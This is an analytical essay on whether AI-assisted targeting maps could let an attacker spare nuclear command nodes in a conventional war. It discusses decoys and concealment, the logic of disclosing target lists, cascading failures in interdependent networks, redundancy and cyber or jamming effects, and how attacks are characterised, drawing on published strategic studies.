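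Decoys usually cause false alarms. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) lists frequent moves and decoys that resemble real launchers among the ways Russia could protect its mobile missiles. An attacker trying to disarm Russia wastes weapons on decoys, but a restrained attacker loses very little by sparing them, since an imitation headquarters in an empty field isn't worth bombing anyway. The restrained attacker loses more if the owner attaches nuclear-looking equipment to a working air-defence site, because the attacker then spares a useful target.

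Adding many decoys also makes the map less credible. In the hypothetical network of 200 nodes, the classifier flagged 36 nodes, 18 of them correctly. If the owner adds 40 decoys and the classifier also flags 36 of the decoys, only 18 of the 72 flags are correct. Officers who learn that three in four flags are false may start to ignore them.

Disguising a nuclear asset as a conventional one has the opposite effect, causing missed nodes. James Acton gave an example of each error in an interview reported in Brown's *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. American intelligence might mistake conventional DF-26 missiles for nuclear ones and conclude that China had escalated, or mistake nuclear ones for conventional and destroy them. HotAir's *Why China Has Not Acted on Western Warnings* (2025) adds that a nuclear DF-26 would probably travel with different support vehicles, but that wartime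 efforts by China to conceal the missiles could easily hide this clue.

False radio traffic can hide real links or create false ones. Martin and colleagues' timing method infers a link when one radio transmits after another more often than chance would explain. If every radio in the network also sends meaningless bursts at random times, the method will miss more real links. If an ordinary relay transmits a few seconds after each message from a nuclear headquarters, the method will infer a link between them that doesn't exist.

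The owner can also design inputs that cause a classifier to make the mistake the owner wants. These adversarial examples are images or other inputs altered so that software misidentifies them, sometimes in ways a person wouldn't notice. McDonnell and colleagues include adversary action against AI systems among the technical problems that could raise nuclear risk. The owner would seldom have a copy of the attacker's classifier to practise on, but it might guess the classifier's weaknesses. In Shaya's radar tests, a network could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it, so parking the vehicle on a different surface might fool similar software.

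A state that fears a disarming strike has reason to disguise its nuclear nodes as ordinary ones and to make other nodes look nuclear. Disguising nuclear nodes is the greater threat to the plans of an attacker trying to avoid them. If disguise cuts the classifier's recall from 90 to 50 per cent, the chance that 60 strikes hit at least one nuclear-relevant node rises from 60 to 99 per cent.

### Does AI favour hiding or finding?

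Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help states hide their forces more than it helps enemies find them. American commanders had long expected the reverse. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that more sensors and faster computers will ever make this possible.

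The data behind the map may be wrong. A report may be enemy disinformation or come from a faulty sensor, so an analyst needs some theory of which reports to trust. More reports can't settle the matter, because they may be unreliable too. In a radio interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters* (2023), Geist said that nobody can make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer".

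Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra data can rule some of them out, but in the hardest cases the computing needed to combine all the data grows faster than anyone can supply it. As a rough illustration, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose which 20 nodes in a network of 200 are nuclear-relevant. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would take about 50 years to check them all. If the network and the number of nuclear-relevant nodes both doubled, it would take more than 10²⁹ years.

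No sensible program would check every possibility, and Lin makes a similar point. The theoretical result applies to the hardest possible battlefield, and commanders may face only easier ones. Approximate answers often take far less computing and may be good enough, provided the assumptions behind them are right. For a map of command nodes, complexity is therefore the weaker of Geist's two reasons. Bad data is harder to overcome, because no amount of computing can recover messages that were never sent.

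Geist also argues that the hider knows more than the searcher. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal point out that a state can model its own forces completely, whereas its enemy must rely on noisy, partial and possibly false data. The state can therefore simulate the enemy's search, test disguises against it and keep those that work. The enemy can't run the equivalent test because it lacks accurate information about the state's forces to check its results against.

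Geist and Blumenthal call software that plans deception in this way a "fog of war machine". It might use a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. The technique is known for producing photographs of people who don't exist, but Geist and Blumenthal say it could also imitate how a military target appears to a sensor. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, so they expect hiders to slip fake elements into their real radio traffic to deny the enemy a clean sample.

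A military may be able to confuse an attacker without a convincing fake. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They suggest that a military could create a similar effect on a battlefield by arranging decoys, false traffic and real equipment so that neither software nor analysts could interpret the sensor data. An attacker trying to spare nuclear nodes would then have to guess which targets to avoid, or spare nearly everything.

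Militaries are rapidly developing and using generative AI to create false radar, thermal and acoustic signatures, according to Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026). Some of the output is intended for enemy software and would be meaningless to a person.

Several specialists quoted by Lin expect AI to help searchers more than hiders, mainly in the hunt for mobile missiles and submarines. The former arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller warns that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, could let an enemy reliably detect forces that are now secure. The strategist Paul Bracken thinks AI could make data from many kinds of sensor more useful by combining it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who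 suggest that developing superintelligent AI could open a window for a disarming strike.

Combining sensors makes disguised sites easier to identify. If one sensor has a 20 per cent chance of revealing what a site is for, five independent sensors have a 67 per cent chance and ten have an 89 per cent chance. Combining sensors also helps expose decoys, since a decoy may have the right shape but the wrong temperature or radio signals. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and a headquarters that uses a buried cable and keeps its radios off may evade all of them at once. More sensors should therefore help more with exposing decoys than with finding silent nodes, which are the greater danger for a restrained attacker.

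Hiding also has drawbacks. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that commanders have often been reluctant to devote resources to deception, and that a trick the enemy sees through is worse than no trick at all. A command system that stays silent is hard to use, and its operators need to practise.

Recent evidence gives Geist some support. Shaya's network did much worse when the scenes changed, although nobody was trying to deceive it. In *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, Singer (2025) argues that militaries repeatedly tricked their enemies in 2025 despite the satellites, drones and AI watching them. One of Singer's examples is Ukraine's truck-borne drone attack on Russian bombers. But that operation only had to stay secret until the attack, while a nuclear headquarters may have to stay hidden for decades from an agency that is looking for it. The operation also didn't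 depend on AI-generated deception.

If Geist is right, an attacker's map will be poor, but the state that hides may also have less to fear. Leaders who are confident that their backup headquarters and spare transmitters remain hidden have less reason to panic when they lose one relay. Suppose that concealment raises the chance of hitting at least one nuclear-relevant node from 60 to 99 per cent, but halves the chance that a hit causes alarm, from 30 to 15 per cent. The overall chance of alarm then falls slightly, from 18 to about 15 per cent. This calculation ignores the average number of hits, which would rise from 0.7 to 3.5 and could itself cause alarm.

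### Why not publish a list?

A state could avoid this guesswork by telling its enemy which nodes to spare. Suppose a government must decide before a war whether to say nothing, publish a truthful list, or publish one padded with conventional sites. The government doesn't know whether the enemy wants to spare its nuclear command system or destroy it.

| The government's choice | If the enemy wants to spare the system | If the enemy wants to destroy the system |
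|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | It hits some nodes by mistake | It has to search for the nodes |
| Truthful list | It spares the nodes, if it believes the list | It has a ready-made target list |
| Padded list | It also spares conventional sites, if it believes the list | It wastes some weapons on conventional sites |

Let *p* be the chance that the enemy wants to destroy the system, *b* the benefit of having a restrained enemy spare the nodes, and *c* the loss from handing a target list to an enemy who wants to disarm the state. A truthful list is better than silence only if

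(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, which is the same as *p* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If the loss would be 20 times as large as the benefit, the government should publish only if it puts the chance of a disarming strike below about 5 per cent. Few governments would be that confident during a war. In 2013 Dmitry Rogozin, then Russia's deputy prime minister, said that precise conventional weapons could destroy 90 per cent of the country's strategic forces within hours. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement* doubt that such a strike would work, but a government that thinks it might work would be foolish to publish a list. It would also be the quickest to panic over a lost radar, so the states where a truthful list would help most are the least likely to publish one.

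The table also shows why an attacker should distrust any list it receives. If the enemy believes the list, padding serves the owner better than the truth, whichever enemy it faces. A restrained attacker will spare a listed node if

(chance that the node is nuclear-relevant) × (harm from hitting a nuclear-relevant node) > (military value of the strike)

If the military value of a strike is a quarter of the harm, the attacker will tolerate a list on which just over one entry in four is genuine. An owner with 20 real nodes could therefore shelter nearly 60 conventional ones. An attacker that fears escalation more is easier to exploit in this way. If it puts the value at a tenth of the harm, the owner could list almost the whole network of 200 nodes.

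AI may be more useful for checking such a list than for compiling one. If the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of identifying each false entry, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one of 60 (1 − 0.9⁶⁰). Adding many false entries would therefore be risky, but an owner who added only five would escape detection 59 per cent of the time. The attacker would also need a suitable way to punish cheating. It could bomb the sites it had exposed, but ignoring the whole list in protest would risk hitting the nuclear nodes it wanted to spare.

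Geist and Blumenthal expect that when both sides can deceive well, neither will trust the other's disclosures, even sincere ones, because each will suspect an elaborate fake.

Honest mistakes are possible too. In the Chinese chapter of *Entanglement*, Tong Zhao and Li Bin say Chinese experts seem to have no common view on whether China has a dedicated nuclear command system, partly because nobody has clearly defined the term. They also describe a secretive system in which agencies and services communicate poorly. Officials in Beijing surely know more than outside experts, but a complete list would require several organisations to share information they normally keep from one another.

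### When partial disclosure could work

A state loses little by naming nodes that its enemy has already found. If Russia listed its early-warning radars, for example, American planners would learn almost nothing new, but an attacker would find it harder to claim afterwards that it hadn't known how Moscow regarded them.

India and Pakistan provide a limited precedent. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the nuclear installations they have promised not to attack. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and similar sites, most of which would be hard to hide and dangerous to bomb. It doesn't cover military command posts, which there are much stronger reasons to keep secret.

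Governments could also name categories of protected systems without giving their locations. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a policy brief by Jiang (2026) for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, proposes that Washington and Beijing explore commitments not to attack AI systems within each other's nuclear command systems. Such commitments would reveal no targets and might stop an operation openly aimed at one of these AI systems. But an attacker could unknowingly break them by attacking a commercial data centre that runs some of the software.

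A government could disclose a node most credibly by removing its conventional functions before asking the enemy to spare it. The attacker would then gain almost no military benefit from bombing the node, and listing it would protect only its nuclear functions. Arms control treaties have sometimes relied on such visible changes. For example, American engineers altered B-1 bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could examine the work. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a relay had stopped carrying air-defence messages, because the change might involve only software and a government could reverse it overnight.

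A state could also wait until war had started and privately warn its enemy away from a site that seemed to be in danger. This would reveal one node instead of the whole network. It would work only if the two governments could still communicate, and the state would be tempted to use the same warning to protect a valuable conventional headquarters.

These methods work best for nodes that are easy to see or to separate from conventional operations. They would help little with a hidden relay that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, which is the kind of node a map is most likely to miss.

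### Is existing mixing deliberate?

If attackers reliably spared nuclear-relevant nodes, a state could protect an air-defence headquarters by moving it into a bunker that houses a nuclear headquarters. Unlike falsely listing the air-defence headquarters as nuclear-relevant, this would work even against an attacker with a perfect map, because the bunker really would be nuclear-relevant.

Mixing conventional functions with a nuclear headquarters protects a bunker only up to a point. Suppose an attacker puts the harm from hitting the bunker at 100 and the value of destroying each conventional function inside at 15. It would spare a bunker with six such functions, worth 90 in all, but attack one with seven, worth 105. The owner doesn't know the attacker's figures, so it might add one function too many and lose the nuclear headquarters as well. A policy of restraint could therefore encourage mixing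 for years and then fail in the first serious war.

Specialists disagree about whether China already mixes its forces for protection. Talmadge has argued that the Chinese military "likely sees some strategic advantage in these linkages", because the risk of nuclear escalation may make the United States less willing to fight. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement* also suspect that Chinese policy may have a strategic purpose.

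Zhao and Li disagree, having found no hard evidence that China mixed its forces to protect conventional weapons. They reviewed published Chinese documents, interviewed experts and held a closed discussion with senior people from the military, the defence industry and research institutes. Chinese strategists care much more about the survival of their nuclear forces, so using those forces as a shield would make little sense to them. Zhao and Li attribute the mixing mainly to engineering and logistical convenience. The dual-use DF-26, for example, gives China more options without a larger nuclear arsenal.

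David Logan, an American specialist on China's missile forces, reached a similar conclusion from open sources. In *China's Missile Forces*, a summary of his study published by The China Story, he describes the land-based missile forces as "moderately entangled". Nuclear and conventional missiles may operate close together, and some look identical from the outside, but they appear to have separate lines of command. If so, this part of China's forces may have fewer shared nodes than many Americans fear, although Chinese military writings envisage closer integration in future.

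Logan traces the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces to the narrower interests of military organisations. Chinese authors say little about the risks but often praise the practical benefits. One official at China's National Defence University, for instance, wrote that missiles with two roles save resources. Such praise is better evidence against a secret strategy than silence alone, since authors may not be allowed to discuss one. It still can't rule one out, and Zhao and Li admit that many of the experts who attend international meetings may not know how China's nuclear forces operate.

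The reasons for keeping nuclear and conventional forces mixed may also differ from the original reasons for mixing them. *Entanglement* reported in 2017 that China was discovering that mixing could help protect its conventional forces, and was reluctant to make them more vulnerable by separating them from its nuclear forces. According to HotAir's article, the nuclear analyst Fiona Cunningham writes that China's nuclear specialists once seemed unaware of foreign warnings about entanglement but now understand the danger well. Jiang likewise describes China's strategic community as concerned about the entanglement of emerging technologies. If Beijing understands the risk and still leaves its forces mixed, the choice is at least partly deliberate, even if cost and bureaucratic habit also contribute.

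China also has older reasons for valuing ambiguity. Under Mao Zedong, according to Zhao and Li, Chinese security policy aimed to keep the enemy as uncertain as possible about China's capabilities and intentions. Many Western strategists, by contrast, believe that making these clear to a rival can prevent inadvertent escalation. More recently, Chinese officials have worried that if they eased American fears of escalation, the United States would act more aggressively. An offer to spare China's nuclear nodes in return for information about them could look to Beijing like an attempt to make conventional war safer for the United States.

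Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov are more definite in their 2017 chapter on Russia. They say that deterring American conventional strikes was not Moscow's reason for putting nuclear and conventional forces on the same bases. Its strategy against such strikes relies on air and missile defences and its own conventional weapons, at least early in a war. They wrote before Ukraine began hitting Russian radars and bomber bases, and Russian planners may since have changed their minds about what mixing the forces can protect.

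Logan warns that if American officials wrongly think China mixed its forces on purpose, they may assume that Beijing has prepared for the consequences, and so approve riskier strikes. Chinese leaders who had never considered the problem would be unprepared for such strikes and more likely to assume the worst. Logan recommends that China keep separate lines of command and communications for its nuclear and conventional missiles, and avoid similar mixing in its navy and air force. Separation would make an attacker's map easier to draw and a mistaken strike less likely, but China's conventional forces would lose whatever protection they now gain from being near nuclear ones.

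## Can a strike be discriminate when nuclear and conventional forces share a system?

Suppose an attacker somehow obtained a perfect map of the enemy's network. The map would nearly solve the problem of avoiding nuclear systems if they were separate from conventional ones, because the attacker could bomb only the conventional nodes. If both forces used the same relay or headquarters, the attacker would know the risk of bombing it but would still have to decide whether to take that risk.

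### Two kinds of precision

A strike is precise in location if the weapon lands where its operator aimed it, and precise in function if it stops only the activity the attacker wanted to stop. Guided weapons usually achieve the first, but better guidance can't ensure the second, which depends on what else relies on the target.

The 1991 air war against Iraq shows that accuracy alone does not make a strike discriminate. Frank Kuhn, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, discusses it in his paper for *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). American strikes damaged or destroyed nearly 88 per cent of Iraq's electricity generating capacity. The blackouts also reduced hospital services, disrupted the water supply and cut crop production. Without electricity, the water pumps would have stopped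 even if every bomb had hit its aim point.

RAND's *Denial Without Disaster*, a four-volume study for the US Air Force, makes a similar distinction (vol. 4, *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024). If nuclear and conventional bombers are parked at the same base but share nothing else, an attacker with very good and very recent surveillance may be able to hit one group and spare the other, though not with weapons that cover a wide area. If both forces depend on the same command post, the exact aim point matters much less. A map can help planners determine whether the post belongs to a nuclear chain of command, but not whether destroying it is worth the risk of escalation.

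Militaries have had some success in sparing things near a target. Kuhn reports that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners used a review method to cut the number of targets with a high risk of harming civilians from about 11,000 to about two dozen. The method includes asking whether a different weapon or mode of attack would do less harm. Such a change can protect a school beside a barracks, but not a nuclear communication link that runs through the targeted relay.

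### The shared-node dilemma

Suppose a radio relay on the Chinese coast passes radar data to air-defence missiles and would also carry launch orders to a nuclear missile brigade. At the illustrative rates used earlier (a 30 per cent chance of alarm and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use after alarm), destroying the relay carries a 0.6 per cent risk of nuclear use, whether or not the attacker knows what it does. Ten such strikes would carry a risk of about 6 per cent if the risks were independent.

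A commander will be strongly tempted to destroy the relay, because sparing it may mean losing aircraft that same night to the missiles it serves, while destroying it will probably have no visible bad consequences. The temptation will be greater because Admiral Samuel Paparo, at his 2024 confirmation hearing to lead American forces in the Pacific, called countering enemy surveillance and command systems "the number one priority", as Kuhn notes.

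Kroenig and Massa (2021) conclude in an Atlantic Council brief that the United States can target its adversaries' dual-capable systems without "undue" nuclear risk. Don Snyder and Alexis Blanc of RAND also think that people have overstated the danger of shared command systems. In *Unraveling Entanglement* (Snyder and Blanc, 2023), they recommend that the United States design its own command system to work at every level of war, study how it would degrade under attack and tell leaders what to expect. This is sensible advice, because a president who expects to keep control of the nuclear forces after losing three relays should be less frightened when those relays fail. But only a system's owner can follow it, so an American planner cannot make China's command system more resilient or brief China's leaders.

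If planners know that a node is nuclear-relevant and strike it anyway, any resulting escalation would not be inadvertent, because they accepted that possibility in advance. Kuhn points out that once policymakers understand an enemy's threshold, avoiding it or deliberately challenging it becomes a policy choice. The strike may still provoke the same fear and response as one ordered in ignorance. Planners may also not know how strongly Beijing would react to losing a relay, even if they have mapped what the relay does.

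This matters when judging whether AI has helped. In the earlier network of 200 nodes, an attacker without a map hit an expected six nuclear-relevant nodes in 60 strikes. Suppose an attacker with a perfect map spares most of the nuclear-relevant nodes but knowingly destroys three because they are too useful to the enemy's air defences. The number of nuclear-relevant nodes destroyed falls by only half, while the number destroyed in ignorance falls to zero, so counting only those destroyed in ignorance would overstate how much AI had helped.

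Explaining the attack's purpose may not help much either. Geist and colleagues describe a case in which China understands that an American strike on a shared node was not aimed at its nuclear forces, but finds the loss so threatening that it launches a limited nuclear strike to stop the attacks.

The map still has some value when a node is shared. A president can weigh a known risk, and planners can look for another way to get the same military result. Suppose the coastal relay serves six radars, and destroying all six would blind the air defences just as well. If only the relay has a nuclear role, the attacker can avoid the dilemma by striking the radars instead, using five more weapons. Software that searched for such substitutes could be very useful. Geist and colleagues recommend preparing several sets of targets that would achieve similar effects, though mainly so that planners have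 options if a president forbids some strikes on the mainland. The dilemma is most severe where there is no practical substitute.

### Cutting a nuclear link without hitting it

An attacker can also spare every nuclear-relevant node on the map and still cut the link between a nuclear headquarters and its missiles. Suppose a headquarters can reach a missile brigade through either a radio relay or a telephone exchange. The map correctly marks all four sites, and the attacker hits none of them. But the relay and the exchange both get their power from a civilian substation, which also supplies an air-defence radar. When the attacker bombs the substation to shut down the radar, the relay and the exchange lose power too.

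The nuclear link keeps working at first because the relay has batteries for eight hours and the exchange has a generator with fuel for three days. If no one repairs the substation or delivers more fuel, the headquarters loses contact with the brigade on the fourth day, when all four protected sites are still undamaged and the attacker may no longer be thinking about the substation.

Destroying an ordinary relay can have a similar effect. Suppose a relay used only for air defence goes down and its messages move to the one that also serves the missile brigade. If the surviving relay can handle 100 messages a minute and now receives 110, 600 messages will be waiting after an hour, and a new one will take six minutes to get through. The owner could prevent this by giving nuclear orders priority, but an outsider may not know whether it has done so.

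The substation was arguably nuclear-relevant all along, since its loss weakened control of nuclear forces, and the map was incomplete. Completing it would mean tracing the electricity, fuel, cooling and software that each command site relies on. If each of the 20 nuclear-relevant nodes in the larger network depended on three outside facilities, the list of sites to spare could grow to 80. Many of the added sites would be ordinary civilian facilities, and some would be attractive targets.

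### How failures spread between networks

Failures can also travel back and forth between networks that depend on each other. During the Italian blackout of 2003, faults in the power grid cut electricity to some switches in the communication network that controlled the grid, according to *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013). Without those switches, some substations lost their control signals and failed as well.

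Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modeled this process mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, and each node needs one partner in the other network to function. First, a random share of the nodes in one network fails, along with their partners. These losses break the networks into fragments, and the model counts any fragment cut off from the main body as failed. The partners of its nodes then fail too, which breaks off more fragments, and the cycle repeats until no more nodes fail.

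When nodes have four links each on average, a single network of this type falls apart completely only after losing 75 per cent of its nodes at random, while the linked pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39 per cent. The pair also collapses suddenly. According to the model's equations, an initial loss of 35 per cent leaves 46 per cent of the nodes working, but a loss of 40 per cent leaves almost none. A single network that lost the same 40 per cent would keep 53 per cent working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, also describes gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

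This is a problem for an attacker who hopes to stop in time. Planners who have watched the enemy's network decline fairly steadily through the early strikes might reasonably assume that the next few will do about as much damage as the last few. Hubs can also lead them to overestimate the network's resilience. Buldyrev and colleagues found that wide variation in the number of connections per node makes a single network more resistant to random failure but makes a linked pair more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

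The model is a poor guide to exact numbers for a military system. Its sharp threshold applies to infinitely large networks and would blur in a network of 200 nodes. Important command posts also have backup power, and attackers don't choose targets at random. Some more realistic studies find larger cascades than simple models predict, and others find smaller ones. *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (Sturaro, Silvestri et al., 2015) compared earlier models with a more detailed one on real and artificial networks, and found that the earlier models severely underestimated cascades.

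However, good management can contain the damage. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) describes a control program that first identified unavoidable failures, then rerouted electricity so that the remaining communication nodes had enough and no power line overloaded. In many scenarios, the result was close to the best possible. Operators under bombardment would find this harder, especially if the attacker also jammed their communications. This research supports the view that damage from a limited strike could spread into a nuclear command system, but it can't show how often that would happen, because all of it concerns civilian infrastructure or abstract networks.

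### When tolerable strikes add up

Redundancy, meaning spare ways to do the same job, makes the first few losses look harmless. Suppose a nuclear headquarters has four independent routes to a missile brigade, each of which works 90 per cent of the time. An order fails to get through only if all four are down at once. The attacker then destroys three routes, one after another.

| Routes left | Chance that an order fails | Added by the latest strike |
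|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | – |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| 2 | 1% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 10% | 9 points |

The third strike does about 100 times as much harm as the first, although the three targets may look identical. If planners judge each strike against the undamaged network, each seems to add only 0.09 percentage points, and they might approve all three expecting a total increase of under 0.3 points. The true increase is almost 10 points. Planners could easily make this mistake if the navy bombs one relay, the air force bombs another and a cyber unit disables the third, each under its own plan.

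Software could recalculate the danger before every strike, but it would need data on which routes still worked, and during a war even their owner might not know that. If the routes shared a power supply, they would not be independent, and the true danger would be higher still.

The pace of the campaign also affects the risk of escalation. Geist and colleagues describe a simple model in which China escalates once the number of targets struck passes a threshold the United States doesn't know. A fast, steady campaign reaches that threshold soonest, while a slow, steady one gives Chinese leaders more time to think but delays the American objective. A campaign that starts slowly and then speeds up may be especially dangerous, because Chinese leaders must decide quickly while imagining how much worse the next days will be.

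### What restraint would cost

Discrimination can fail because it constrains military operations too much. *Denial Without Disaster* found that, of the factors the United States controls, the choice of targets has the strongest influence on escalation, but also that restraint has military disadvantages. The study's first volume, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, warns that the United States might have to fight more slowly, strike less ideal targets and operate from farther away than it would like.

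The drawbacks are greatest if the United States spares the whole Chinese mainland. Geist and colleagues note that it could not then bomb most command sites, bomber and fighter bases, missile launchers, equipment for tracking and attacking satellites, or invasion troops who had not yet sailed. They think the war would probably last longer and kill more people in Taiwan and in the American forces. A narrower policy of distinguishing nuclear from conventional targets one at a time would also slow the campaign, put intelligence aircraft and sensors at risk, and cause some missions to fail because crews could not meet the rules for firing.

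A longer war could cancel the nuclear benefit of restraint. Suppose an unrestrained war lasts 30 days and carries a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear use each day, or about 3 per cent in total. If restraint cuts the daily risk by a third but makes the war last 60 days, the total rises to nearly 4 per cent. Restraint that doubles the length of a war must at least halve the daily risk to be worthwhile on nuclear grounds alone. Nobody knows the real figures, and *Denial Without Disaster* does not estimate them.

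Wargames give some idea of how officials might behave. In the study's second volume, Cochran, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined publicly reported games about Taiwan, including 24 that CSIS ran with current and former American officials among the players. In the games that allowed strikes on the Chinese mainland, players made them about half the time, and about half of those strikes were limited to a few coastal targets tied to the invasion. Players usually attacked ships first and turned to the mainland after setbacks, often because they had used up their long-range anti-ship missiles in the first few days. Some said that with enough of these missiles they would not have needed to strike the mainland.

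Anger also mattered. One organiser said that after senior air force leaders had lost their bases a couple of times, "the gloves came off". Once players started striking the mainland, they mainly hit ports and air bases, but also regional headquarters, communication nodes and satellite ground stations. No player deliberately attacked Chinese nuclear forces, but in one game American strikes on naval facilities on Hainan hit infrastructure that served China's nuclear missile submarines, and the players representing China said that the United States was dangerously close to a nuclear red line.

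A better map might prevent a mistake like the Hainan strike, but even a perfect one would not give players who are short of missiles another way to sink ships. Cochran and colleagues acknowledge that the games are an imperfect guide to what a president would do. The results still suggest that ammunition stocks could affect restraint at least as much as intelligence does.

Mark Gunzinger, a former bomber pilot and Pentagon official, objects to sparing the mainland. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners call strikes there highly escalatory while assuming that China will bomb American bases in Japan and Guam. He would consider deterring such attacks by warning Beijing that they could lead to strikes on the mainland. This is a strong argument against sparing all of China but a weaker one against sparing a few shared nodes, because the United States could still carry out the threat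 against hundreds of other targets. Kuhn, who favours using existing American targeting procedures to lower nuclear risk, accepts that restrictions can weaken a military campaign and calls for more study of how to balance that goal against military effectiveness.

### Temporary and reversible effects

An attacker might avoid the dilemma by disabling a shared node for an hour instead of destroying it. For example, it could jam the relay's radio link while its bombers passed, or freeze the relay's software with a cyber operation. Kuhn notes that many analysts consider such methods less escalatory than bombs and suggests studying them as a substitute for attacks on dual-capable systems.

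Jamming a shared relay instead of bombing it could greatly reduce the time the nuclear link is down. Jamming it for one hour on each of ten nights would interrupt the link for 10 hours, compared with 720 hours if the relay were bombed and repairs took 30 days. The owner also gets some evidence of the attacker's restraint each time the link comes back.

Cyber operations could in principle go further by disabling a shared node's air-defence software while leaving its nuclear channel alone. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is some precedent for such selective code. It infected roughly 100,000 computers but sabotaged only equipment set up like that at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers reportedly tested it on replica centrifuges. Few attackers could build a replica of a Chinese nuclear headquarters to test on, and a mistake in the code might shut down the nuclear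 channel they meant to protect.

Temporary effects are also less useful in war than lasting ones. In May 1999 NATO scattered conductive filaments over Serbian power installations and blacked out much of the country. Engineers restored most of the supply within about a day, and NATO later attacked the electricity system with explosives. A commander who needs to disable a relay for a month will be tempted to use explosives too.

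The more serious objection is that the victim may not know the effect is temporary. During the outage, a headquarters is equally unable to reach its missiles whether the cause is jamming or a bomb. Geist and colleagues count electronic and cyber attacks alongside physical ones as ways to disrupt the emergency messages that China's nuclear forces rely on. Acton and colleagues think cyber operations against shared command systems may be especially risky, and that China seems particularly worried about them. Code that has frozen one program might be able to freeze others, and engineers could take days to find out whether it can.

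An hour-long outage would also be long enough to help a disarming strike, because the attacker would need to disable the enemy's command system only while its own missiles were in flight, which would take half an hour or less. If the United States promised that the relay would be working again by morning, Chinese leaders would have to consider that a government about to attack their missiles would make the same promise.

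## Could AI help the side under attack judge what the attack is for?

If leaders lose contact with a missile brigade for an hour, they have to decide whether the enemy is blinding their air defences or preparing to destroy the missiles. That decision is the hardest part of attack characterisation, which optimists hope AI could make quicker and more reliable. The American warning system best illustrates the process because it has by far the fullest public record, although American forces would be the attackers in many of the scenarios that worry analysts.

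### From a satellite to the President

The most detailed account comes from Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a research group that obtained a redacted copy of the military's 2011 instruction on missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes a three-step process of detection, discrimination and notification. Some of the equipment has changed since 2011, but Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

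Infrared satellites are the first sensors to detect a missile launch. They look for the heat of a rocket motor, which operators and software must distinguish from solar glare, the aurora and other background noise. The satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Such satellites have long served both nuclear and conventional missions. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the United States launched the first of an earlier generation in 1970 to warn of a Soviet attack, used that generation to spot Iraqi missiles in 1991, and retired the last two in September 2026. Their successors send data to both the nuclear warning network and a separate network for regional commanders.

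Discrimination means deciding whether the object threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Analysts judge this from its location and direction, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain can track it in flight. The radars also check the satellites' detections, because something that looks like a rocket in infrared will seldom look like one on radar. The American system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor detect a threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

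Notification sends the results to command centres. In the Cold War procedure described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the duty director at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, spoke to the sensor sites while the Pentagon set up a conference call. The director then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America. Worrying events lead to further calls with more senior people and eventually with the President. An intercontinental attack might leave 15 to 30 minutes for all this, according to *On the Precipice* (2026), a study by Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser.

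Most alarms don't get past the early stages of review. According to 1980s figures cited by Hayes, the number of conferences held to evaluate possible threats had quadrupled since the late 1970s, but only six events went on to a threat assessment conference, the next level up.

Under the 2011 instruction, notification should give commanders the "who, what, when, and where" of an event. The list does not include why, so the people on the conference call have to work that out themselves.

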